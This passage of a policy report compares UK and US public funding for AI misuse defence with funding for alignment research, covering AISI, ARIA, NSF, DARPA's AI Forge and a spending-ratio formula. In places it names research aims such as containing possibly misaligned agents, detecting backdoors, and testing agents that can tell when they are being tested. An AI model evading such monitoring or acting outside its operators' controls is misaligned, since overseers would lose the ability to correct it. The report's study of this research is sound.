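The equal-cost method assigns £24 million a year to the four misuse areas, compared with £18 million for alignment. The ratio of misuse to alignment spending within AISI is therefore about 1.3, or 2 if only the control and alignment teams count as alignment research. Both ratios are uncertain, but they suggest that AISI takes misuse and misalignment about equally seriously. CAISI has no documented alignment spending. The estimate describes AISI as it was in 2025, and its priorities may have changed since. In October 2026, for example, the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier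 AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. The four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), became public the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee.

The directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Both passages are in the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A further extract, in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), describes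 current safety techniques as having "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

These passages support giving more weight to alignment and control, because they describe limitations in the methods that these two teams are trying to improve, but they contain no request for money or proposal to move it between teams. AISI had already said in its 2025 agenda that no known method could reliably prevent sufficiently capable systems from getting round safeguards. By November 2026, the directors had changed their view of how quickly such systems might arrive.

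Burnham responded by giving AISI more work on standards and testing. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offer AI companies independent evaluation of their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries. The announcement contains no new money for alignment research. It mentions spending on frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services, but ministers had settled that spending in the October Budget, a month before the letter. Unless AISI hires more people, the new duties could take researchers away from the alignment problems that its directors had just described to the Prime Minister.

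## The UK's October 2026 AI funding package

HM Treasury announced £415 million for AI security on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. It assigned £295 million to biological and cyber defence and £120 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. This ratio does not compare misuse defence with alignment research, because the £295 million pays for defences against threats that exist without AI, and AISI works on both misuse and loss of control. On Budget day the government reportedly added £40 million for a unit to deal with AI systems that operate outside their intended controls.

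The package's figures still come closest to allowing a direct comparison of the two kinds of spending. The Treasury published all the main amounts together, in one currency and at one stage of the budget process, whereas the American figures mix requests, authorisations and appropriations from different years. All the British sums are plans, which departments can change.

### What the money will pay for

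Biosecurity receives the most, with £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for the AI Biosecurity Lab, and the other £65 million will strengthen surveillance for biological threats and help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against priority pathogens. The initiative also involves three existing public bodies that deal with human health, animal and plant health, and defence science.

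The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Its first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will also work with the medicines regulator on preparing for health emergencies and on rules for drugs designed by AI. The Cabinet Office wants philanthropists to contribute, so the lab's total funding could grow without more public money.

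Several companies will give the lab access to their technology. Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide AI models of biology. OpenAI is offering access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. This access may be as useful to the lab as the computing credits, because safeguards that stop the public from getting answers about pathogens can also hinder vaccine researchers.

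AISI will use its additional £120 million to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. The 2025 Spending Review had already given the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If the two sums cover the same years, AISI's budget will rise by half. That is a large increase for a government body, but AISI will still spend much less than the companies whose models it tests. The extra money is about $160 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, while Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

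The £60 million National Cyber Shield will defend British networks with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the plan, as SecurityWeek described it in July 2026, some AI agents would act as attackers to look for weaknesses, while others would automatically repair them and contain any breaches, working across government and private organisations. Of the £60 million, £25 million is for a challenge fund open to British AI and cyber security firms. This is slightly more than the prize money in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, about £23 million at the same exchange rate. The government will also look into a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

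The remaining £70 million will set up a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV, which will use AI tools to search for security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Two pilots of this approach on the government's own systems have already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems. The two counts may overlap.

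Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, notes that the Treasury did not say when the new cyber tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight. The second omission bears on alignment because an agent with permission to repair software on a hospital's network could also break it, so the government will need a way to control its own defensive systems. If it requires human approval for every repair, it will lose much of the speed that makes such agents attractive.

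### How the items are classified

HM Treasury listed all these programmes under the heading "AI Security". Classified by stated purpose, they fall into two of the four classes.

| Item | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | General defence |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | General defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | General defence |
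| NERV Centre | £70 million | General defence |
| Addition to AISI's budget | £120 million | Mixed programme |

People are most likely to misclassify the lab, because its name combines AI with biosecurity. The Cabinet Office says the lab's mission is to strengthen biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI". The lab will therefore use AI as a tool, and the threats it works on will include natural outbreaks.

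The Cabinet Office mentions misuse, warning that more capable AI could "lower barriers to harmful activity" and including risks enabled by AI in the lab's remit. But it gives no separate amount for these risks, and neither of the lab's first two tasks is specific to them. AI-specific work would include testing whether models can help someone make a pathogen, which AISI already does. It would also include checking DNA orders for sequences designed by AI to avoid detection, but the Treasury listed no money for this.

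The cyber programmes can more plausibly be counted as a response to AI. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can now find vulnerabilities in minutes that once took weeks to find, and that they exploit flaws much faster than anyone can patch them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had not yet seen AI carry out every stage of a real intrusion by itself, so the government is preparing partly for attacks it expects. Even so, the NERV Centre will look for ordinary software flaws, as the teams in DARPA's contest did.

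Ministers' explanations support a broader classification. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that the investment would keep the UK "one step ahead of those who seek to use AI to do us harm". Anyone who classifies programmes by ministers' motives could reasonably count most of the £295 million as misuse defence. However, in the same announcement the government also justified the money as support for economic growth, British companies and independence from foreign technology. It did not indicate there how much it would have spent for each reason alone.

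Under the strict rule, the 24 October package contains no separately funded AI-specific misuse defence or alignment research, so its spending ratio cannot be calculated. Some of AISI's money will go to each purpose. If the institute divides the £120 million in the proportions estimated for its existing budget, about £33 million will go to alignment research, but the Treasury has not committed it to this split.

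### The missing time periods

HM Treasury did not state a funding period for any of the four security programmes, although some smaller items have one. The AI Economics Institute, for example, will receive £23 million over three years.

Without the funding periods, the annual cost cannot be calculated and the ratio is less certain. If every programme runs for the same number of years, the annual ratio equals the overall ratio of about 2.5. But a new laboratory might need a longer commitment than an existing institute. If the defence money lasted four years and AISI's lasted two, the annual ratio would be about 1.2. If those periods were reversed, it would be about 4.9.

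Ministers may also revise funding for the later years. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a future spending review and a 10 Year Plan, either of which could change how much departments receive.

### How one package acquired several totals

News organisations reported the package as £415 million, about £600 million, £621 million or more than £700 million. The totals differ because they cover different sets of programmes, and each is defensible as a sum.

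The government did not present a consolidated total, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), so reporters had to add up the items themselves. EconoTimes arrived at £415 million for the four security programmes. It then added six items worth £206 million:

- £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies
- £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts
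- £30 million for local AI partnerships with regional mayors
- £23 million for the AI Economics Institute
- £18 million for a chip design academy
- £15 million for a prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, beginning with health care.

This brought the sum to £621 million, which Reuters rounded to "around £600 million".

| Reported total | Who reported it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
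| £415 million | EconoTimes | The four security programmes |
| About £600 million | Reuters | The security programmes and support for industry, skills and research |
| £621 million | EconoTimes | The same items, without rounding |

Reuters described the money as "largely geared towards" defence against threats from AI, which is fair, since two-thirds of the listed money is for the security programmes. Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and* (2026) instead reported the whole sum as a pledge to protect the public from AI threats. This counts a chip academy and investments in robotics companies as defence, and overstates funding for the security programmes by almost half.

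Koopman (2026) gave the largest total on Budget day, 28 October, putting the package at more than £700 million in *Budget 2026*, an article for the newspaper City AM. She reported two additions, the £40 million unit for uncontrolled AI systems and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals, schools and local authorities. These and the earlier items total £685 million. The rest may include research on AI and jobs, which would add £20 million over two years, or a new NCSC centre in Manchester to train government specialists, for which Reuters could find no published amount. City AM described the £700 million in its headline as a boost for British technology firms, although much of the same money had been presented elsewhere as spending on public protection.

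These totals exclude companies' contributions to the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's figure of "up to £300mn" for the lab includes them, but only £100 million is public money. Using the Cabinet Office's figure would raise the total for biological and cyber defence from £295 million to £495 million, and its ratio to AISI's funding from 2.5 to 4.1, although government spending would be unchanged.

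### The Budget-day unit for uncontrolled AI

The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is the only item in the reported package aimed mainly at loss of control. Koopman reported that it will respond to incidents and monitor AI agents that operate outside their intended controls, as more businesses and public services use systems that can act on their own. The unit did not appear in the Treasury's list of 24 October.

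The funding is larger than the Alignment Project's total of over £27 million, but the unit has a different purpose. An incident team responds after a system has acted against its operators, while alignment researchers try to prevent that. The unit may also develop better ways of monitoring agents, which would count towards alignment research, but Koopman gives no separate figure for that work.

An agent can also leave its intended controls because an attacker has hijacked it, as happened in CAISI's tests of Chinese models. A response team would have to deal with both cases and might not know at first which one it faced, so the unit is best classed as a mixed programme. Including both Budget-day additions gives £319 million for general defence and £160 million for mixed programmes, which lowers the ratio from about 2.5 to 2.

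The government had begun planning for such incidents before the Budget. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said that the NCSC and AISI were studying how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. It warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. The new unit seems intended to pay for that work.

### The AI minister's speech

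Narayan had set out the government's aims in a speech at Imperial College London, also on 12 October. He said Britain needed machines that helped scientists, care workers and businesses, and "above all, machines that leave us, human beings, in charge". Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the task with regulating factories during the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate to enforce them, starting with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

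The comparison supports paying for expertise as well as passing laws. The extra money for AISI fits that argument well, because AISI's staff can test whether a company's claims about its model are true, as an inspector could check conditions in a mill. The rest of the £415 million fits less well, because it pays for protection against attackers and disease and does little to keep AI systems under human control.

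When the Treasury announced the package twelve days later, Narayan spoke of threats "from cyber attacks to biological risks" and did not mention human control. The emphasis had changed more than the policy. On the day of his speech, he had also said he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack with AI, and the government's case had included both aims from the start.

The government may be relying more on law than on research grants to keep AI under human control. It is considering strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI systems that evade human oversight. It may also set up a way to report near misses, in which a system almost causes serious harm. Narayan told AI companies to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

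Such rules cost the government far less than a cyber defence centre, so a small budget for loss of control does not prove that ministers are ignoring it. However, companies can only obey a rule to control AI if they have methods that work, and AISI knows of none that is reliable against sufficiently capable systems. Without more alignment research, the rules would either stop companies from releasing their most capable systems or let them release systems that nobody knew how to control.

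The public finances also limited what ministers could announce. The OBR expects debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it forecast in the spring, largely because of the conflict in the Middle East, and the Chancellor, John Healey, had rejected broad tax rises. The full £621 million is less than 5% of one year's extra interest. Finding new money for AI security in a tight Budget suggests that ministers take AI risks seriously, but it is weak evidence of how they rank misuse against misalignment.

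### Reactions to the package

The outside reactions that journalists reported were mostly about cyber security and business. Stan quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, who said that AI was exposing weaknesses in digital systems and giving hostile people new ways to exploit them. He spoke after software flaws known as PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline, which made the case for cyber defence unusually clear. No comparable public failure had drawn attention to alignment that week.

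Koopman quoted Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the consultancy Valliance, who welcomed the focus on safety but wanted clearer guidance for businesses. Neither compared the money for misuse defence with that for alignment.

AISI's directors came closer to doing so a month later, when they wrote to the Prime Minister and warned about the limits of current safety techniques.

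## Other public funding of alignment research

Outside AISI and CAISI, the largest programmes with published totals are those of the UK research agency ARIA (£59 million), Canada's AI safety institute (C$50 million) and the US National Science Foundation (NSF, $20 million). Only part of this money is for alignment research. NSF has closed its programme to new applicants, and ARIA has redirected much of its funding towards cyber defence. DARPA's new AI Forge programme is closer to alignment research than either, but DARPA has not announced a total budget for it.

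| Programme | Total | Period | Annualised amount | Part that is alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, partly private | Awards in fiscal 2023 and 2024 | $10 million | $1.4 million to $7.5 million a year of public money |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | About £17 million | Up to about £11 million a year |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | C$10 million | Unknown |
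| DARPA, AI Forge | Unknown | From 2026 | Unknown | 8 to 10 of its 15 research challenges |

The first three annualised amounts are averages of planned spending. The alignment figures are estimates, explained below.

### The National Science Foundation's safety grants

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 with the philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system uses machine learning, as in a self-driving car or a tool for medical diagnosis. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system and under what conditions it would hold, then support the claim with mathematics or rigorous experiments.

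NSF's call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) covered some central problems of alignment. It called for developers to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", as the coin-collecting agent did when it kept going to the coin's old location. It also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. The call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so none of the money was for misuse defence.

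NSF planned to award $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, which NSF would pass on to researchers. If the $20 million total includes that grant, the public contribution is $15 million, or $7.5 million per award year.

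NSF said the first round would give 11 projects $10.9 million in total, or about $990,000 each. Most of the projects involve machines that act in the physical world. One team is stress-testing self-driving car software in rare situations that could make it fail, and another is studying how power systems behave during unexpected events. These projects may prevent serious accidents, but they address errors, such as a car failing to recognise a hazard, rather than AI systems pursuing goals that their operators cannot correct.

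Two of the projects are much closer to alignment research. Researchers at Harvard University are looking for theoretical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended. A team at two other universities is developing ways to verify and enforce constraints on what AI systems generate, partly to align them with human values. A third project, at Princeton University, could also count because it monitors robots and intervenes when they are about to do something unsafe.

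If only the Harvard project and the work on generated content count as alignment research, and all projects cost the same, alignment research received 18% of the programme's money. That share of the $15 million of public funding comes to about $1.4 million per award year. If the whole programme counts, the figure is $7.5 million per award year. This report defines alignment research as work directed at loss of control, so the lower figure is better for comparison with misuse defences. The higher figure suits an analyst who counts any research on making AI reliable.

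Researchers spend the money more slowly than NSF awards it. If NSF committed the full $20 million, including the private money, and the grants last three to four years, spending would be $5 million to $6.7 million a year while both rounds were running.

At least some of the second round seems to have gone ahead. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers of computer-controlled physical systems, lists a grant to George Mason University for testing and repairing the software of self-driving cars. The award number begins with 24, so the grant probably dates from fiscal 2024. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes grants from the year before.

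NSF has since archived the call, so researchers can no longer apply, though the last grants could run until about 2028. In budget figures for fiscal 2026, NSF put its AI funding across all fields at more than $630 million a year. Even the programme's planned annual round of $10 million was less than 2% of that.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began Safeguarded AI in mid-2024. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. Specialists would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen there. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid and prove that its proposal met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and the operators would use only proposals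 that passed.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be simple even if the AI system is not. But a proof covers only the model and the specification. If the specialists left something important out of either, a proposal could pass the check and still cause harm.

This plan targeted the risks of advanced AI itself. ARIA hoped that working examples would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind. In an early description, ARIA said it aimed to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". Given this original stated purpose, the whole £59 million could reasonably count as alignment research, since a gatekeeper is a way to control a system that may be misaligned.

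ARIA changed direction in stages. In late 2025 it cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit that would have developed specialised machine learning for the programme. Up to five teams had already received money to prepare full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have selected none of the applicants.

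The agency later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, which was meant to show that the method worked in fields such as energy and clinical trials. It let the first-round projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, gives a political reason as well as the technical one. Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and so decided to concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA had also hoped that AI useful for both good and dangerous purposes might not become openly available, but it believed events had shown otherwise. If attackers can obtain such AI without going through a gatekeeper, the software they attack has to be stronger.

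ARIA moved the £18 million to its tooling strand, which is building open-source software for writing and checking proofs. It chose cyber security as the first application. The programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes an effort to improve "societal resilience" by verifying critical systems. It lists eight cyber security projects worth £22 million.

### How the cyber projects work

Computer scientists have long been able to prove that a program does what its specification requires, but the work is slow. Verifying about 9,300 lines of code in one operating-system kernel took roughly 27 person-years, according to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). AI systems can now search for proofs much faster. In a test of more than 12,000 specifications, they produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another.

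ARIA wanted its teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles. Each team would spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, and an independent team would then spend a week trying to break it. In the last week, the original team would study the results and choose a harder target. The independent testing matters because attackers may find a weakness that the specification doesn't cover.

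The call was for £20 million. Applications for the first batch closed on 1 July 2026, so the awards are new public money from the second half of the year, but they went mainly to defence against attackers. ARIA is still accepting applications, and the total may rise above £22 million.

These projects fit the category of AI-specific misuse defence better than DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did, because ARIA chose its targets with attackers who use AI in mind and named that threat in the call. A verified program also keeps out attackers who don't use AI, which is a reason to count the work as general defence instead. Either way, most of the £22 million is not for alignment research. The exception is work on containing AI agents, which ARIA lists among the subjects. If one of the eight projects were on this subject and the money were split equally, that project would receive £2.75 million.

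### How much of ARIA's programme is still alignment research?

Subtracting the cyber projects from the £59 million leaves £37 million, or about £10.6 million a year over three and a half years. This is an upper limit for the tooling strand, because Ammann still had money to allocate to applications in May 2026 and some of the £37 million went to earlier projects.

Another calculation gives a similar result. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of an earlier funding round, lists £14.2 million for two parts of the tooling strand. Adding the £18 million from the cancelled award gives £32.2 million, or about £9.2 million a year, excluding the strand's grants for mathematical theory.

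Some of this work is alignment research, though it isn't labelled as such. Ammann wants tools that let a few people supervise many AI agents doing research faster than anyone could follow unaided, which she calls scalable oversight. Of the 22 theory projects ARIA lists, one is titled "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" and another aims to certify the behaviour of AI agents. Most of the others develop mathematical languages for describing complex systems, which could help people control AI but could equally help them design a medical device.

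Ammann also wrote that AI's usefulness to the programme for finding proofs would depend partly on how aligned and reliable AI systems were, and that ARIA would monitor whether alignment methods kept working as the systems improved. This suggests that ARIA expects other researchers to do much of the alignment work.

Counting half of the tooling money would give roughly £5 million a year. The half is a guess, since ARIA gives no such split. Counting none of the money would leave out the work on oversight, while counting the full £10.6 million would include a good deal of general-purpose mathematics. Using the original £59 million would give almost £17 million a year, more than three times as much.

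ARIA's shift towards cyber security looks sharper in annual spending than in the totals. If the eight cyber projects began on schedule in September 2026 and run until the end of November 2027, they will cost about £17.6 million a year. During that period ARIA would be spending more on cyber security than on its tools, even if all of the remaining £37 million went to the tools.

### DARPA's AI Forge

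AI Forge is the research programme that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended. DARPA leads it with NSF, and CAISI advises. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and used the results to choose 15 research challenges.

DARPA's interest is military. *AI Forge* (2026), a DARPA research agenda, argues that companies have little commercial reason to solve problems that arise when AI systems take part in life-or-death operations. However, it defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is very close to this report's definition of alignment research. A method that stops a military agent from pursuing the wrong goal might also work on a commercial agent.

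The five challenges on control include some of the main problems in the field. One is to train models to recognise when they are uncertain and ask a person for guidance. Another is to build secure environments for agents that may be misaligned. DARPA also wants ways to correct a running agent, for example by removing its access to a tool, and tests that predict how an agent will behave even if it can tell that it is being tested. The fifth, recording where each part of an AI system came from, is useful for oversight but also for ordinary software security.

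Most of the interpretability challenges are alignment research too. DARPA wants to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions and to trace failures that develop over many steps. It warns that automated explanations can be fluent but wrong, which makes operators overconfident. The challenge on judging AI-generated science is harder to classify, because it is partly about overseeing systems that know more than their users and partly about improving science.

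The last five challenges are about attackers, including deliberately corrupted training data and adversaries who change their methods as defences improve, so they are closer to misuse defence. Of the other ten, eight are clearly alignment research and two partly are, which puts alignment at between 53% and 67% of the list. DARPA has not said that it will divide the money evenly among the challenges.

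DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities dated 1 June 2026, said that projects would cost between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher" and last up to a year. The agency expected to fund "several" each year. If it funded five a year, to take an illustrative number, they would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million, of which roughly $2 million to $10 million would be for alignment research if the awards followed the list of challenges.

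Even the low end of DARPA's range is above the average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000. But the Alignment Project was open to researchers anywhere, while DARPA expects to require the main researchers to be US citizens or permanent residents. One-year projects also suit engineering better than the long theoretical work that AISI has supported.

DARPA's notice was a request for information and could not lead directly to a contract. It received nearly 130 responses, so universities appear to want the money. A non-profit will run the forum that selects and manages the projects, which DARPA said would launch in the summer of 2026. In August, the programme's manager set out its structure in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). DARPA and NSF are to provide the base funding. AI companies are to contribute computing and credits for their models, which do not count as government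 spending.

AI Forge shows that the US government regards some alignment problems as matters of national security. Its contribution to total spending cannot yet be estimated reliably without a budget or a list of awards.

### Research on attacks against AI systems

Several other programmes study whether AI systems behave as intended, often because an enemy may interfere with them. The easiest way to judge a programme's purpose is to ask who or what is expected to cause the failure.

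DARPA's SABER programme is the clearest case of research on hostile interference. It is setting up a team to attack the AI in military vehicles and drones so that the armed forces can find the weaknesses first. The team may use hacking or physical objects that confuse a vehicle's sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). SABER is a defence programme rather than alignment research because an enemy who deceives a drone's camera exploits a fault in the drone's perception, not in its goals.

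IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors that attackers had hidden in AI models. Like CAISI's search for backdoors in foreign models, this work could also help to detect deceptive models, but it counts as security research under the stated-purpose rule.

DARPA's CLARA programme combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning to make AI more dependable in tasks such as medical decisions and supply-chain planning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The programme does not assume an adversary and, like most of NSF's safety grants, is mainly about preventing errors. Its funding belongs in a broad total for reliable AI but not in a strict total for alignment.

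ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, a borderline case, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely on people's behalf. An agent that can verify what another agent tells it is harder to cheat, whether the other agent is misaligned or working for a fraudster. The programme's main purpose is secure cooperation, so counting the whole sum as alignment research would nearly double ARIA's apparent contribution without representing any more work on making models do what people intend.

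Leaving out all four programmes probably makes the alignment total a little too low, because some of their methods will be useful against misaligned systems. Counting them in full would be a larger error, since a safeguard against outside attackers may not restrain a misaligned system.

### Canada and other governments

Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute supports independent research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and government projects through the National Research Council. It is a mixed programme because its remit includes both the misuse of AI and the safety of AI systems themselves. The share of the budget that goes to alignment is unknown, but each tenth would be C$1 million a year.

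The institute is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project, so some of its money may already be in that fund's total.

Other governments have set up comparable bodies, though these differ considerably. For example, the European AI Office is mainly a regulator, while China's association is a network of existing institutions.

| Place | Main public body | Annual alignment funding |
|---|---|---|
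| European Union | European AI Office, part of the European Commission | Unknown |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Unknown |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Unknown |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, at the state research institute ETRI | Unknown |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Unknown |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Unknown |

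These unknown amounts are not zero. Even a complete set of institute budgets would leave out alignment research that governments fund through universities and general science programmes, where it may appear under headings such as trustworthy AI or robotics. The gaps do not affect a comparison limited to the United States and the United Kingdom, but they make any worldwide total for public alignment spending unreliable.

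## How large the gap is under different definitions

The US government spends about four times as much each year on misuse defence as on alignment research if only programmes aimed at AI misuse count. If all biodefence counts, the ratio is above 2,000. The UK's annual ratio is about 1.5 under the narrow definition and at least 4 under a broader one. All these figures rely on estimates of how spending is divided within mixed programmes, but the choice of definition affects the US ratio far more than the estimates do.

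### The programmes side by side

The table converts sterling to dollars at $1.33 to the pound, the rate Reuters used when it reported the UK's October package of £600 million as $800 million. Confidence is high where a law or official page gives a current annual amount, medium where the figure needs one modest assumption, and low where it depends on a guess about how long the money will last, how an agency divides it, or whether Congress will provide it.

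HM Treasury gave no period for its security programmes, so the table's annual figures for the British plans are based on three years, the period Stan reports for the AI Economics Institute in the same package. The annual figures would be 50% larger if the money were spread over two years and 25% smaller if it were spread over four.

| Programme | Class | Annualised amount | Budget stage | Confidence |
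|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| CISA | General defence | $2.6 billion | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | High |
| BARDA, Project BioShield and the stockpile | General defence | About $2.8 billion | Appropriation, fiscal 2024 | Medium |
| AI Cyber Challenge | General defence | $15.5 million | Prizes, 2023 to 2025 | Medium |
| DNA screening standards | AI-specific misuse defence | $5 million | Bill in Congress | Low |
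| CAISI | Mixed programme | $15 million | Appropriation and loan, fiscal 2026 | Medium |
| NSF safety grants | Alignment research | $1.4 million | Awards, fiscal 2023 and 2024 | Low |
| AI Forge, alignment part | Alignment research | $2 million to $10 million | No published budget | Low |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | |
| October package, biology and cyber | General defence | $131 million | Plan | Low |
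| ARIA, cyber projects | AI-specific misuse defence | $23 million | Plan, to November 2027 | Medium |
| AISI, existing budget | Mixed programme | $88 million | Stated annual budget | High |
| AISI, October addition | Mixed programme | $53 million | Plan | Low |
| National Agentic Security Unit | Mixed programme | $18 million | Plan | Low |
| ARIA, tools for proofs | Alignment research | $7 million | Plan | Low |
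| Alignment Project, UK public money | Alignment research | $7 million | Awards | Low |

CAISI's $15 million is higher than the $10 million ceiling Congress set for 2026 because it includes borrowed money. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, CAISI has a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was for building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards.

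Neither government publishes an annual total for alignment research, so every alignment figure in the table is an estimate. In both countries, much of the money that might pay for this research goes to a safety institute that does not break down its budget by purpose.

AISI's existing budget is almost six times CAISI's. The UK spends an estimated £28 million ($37 million) a year on alignment, including about £18 million from AISI and the rest from ARIA and the Alignment Project. The American equivalent is about $2.9 million, based on $1.4 million from NSF and a guess of $1.5 million for CAISI. AI Forge could raise that to between $5 million and $13 million.

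The American and British figures for general defence cannot be compared. The large American amounts are the full budgets of long-established programmes, while the British figure is only the new money announced on 24 October. It excludes existing UK spending on vaccines, public health and the country's cyber agency. It also excludes the Government Cyber Action Plan, which has over £210 million according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, and a further £90 million mentioned in the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026).

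### A formula for the spending ratio

Let M be spending on misuse defence, A the funding that a government names as alignment research, and E the budget of mixed programmes. If mixed programmes spend a share m of their budget on misuse and a share a on alignment, the spending ratio is:

R = (M + mE) / (A + aE)

The two shares add up to at most 1. They can add up to less because safety institutes also do work that belongs to neither side, such as CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models.

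In the UK package of 24 October, M is £295 million if all the biological and cyber programmes count as misuse defence. A is zero, and E is the £120 million for AISI. These are totals for the whole package, not annual spending. Most of the shares below are illustrative, but those in the third row come from the earlier estimate based on AISI's eleven research areas.

| Alignment share (a) | Misuse share (m) | Misuse defence, £ million | Alignment, £ million | R |
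|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 295 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 325 | 60 | 5.4 |
| 0.27 | 0.36 | 339 | 33 | 10.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 355 | 30 | 11.8 |
| 0 | Any | 295 to 415 | 0 | No finite ratio |

In the second row, for example, AISI spends a quarter of its new money on misuse and half on alignment. Total spending is then 295 + 0.25 × 120 = 325 on misuse and 0.5 × 120 = 60 on alignment, a ratio of about 5.4.

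Even if AISI spent all of its £120 million on alignment, the government would be putting 2.5 times as much into biological and cyber defence. This is the lowest possible ratio, so if those programmes count as misuse defence, the package favours misuse defence however AISI divides its money.

The ratio R has no maximum. It grows without limit as the alignment share approaches zero, and is undefined when the share is zero. Describing this as "infinitely more" spending on misuse defence would be misleading, because AISI will presumably give its alignment team some of the money.

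The misuse share, m, has much less effect than a. Raising m from 0 to 0.5 increases the figure from £295 million to £355 million, or by about a fifth, while halving a doubles the ratio.

Under the strict definition, the £295 million counts as general defence, so M is zero. The formula then reduces to m/a, so the amount AISI receives doesn't affect the ratio. With the shares estimated from AISI's research areas, the ratio is about 1.3.

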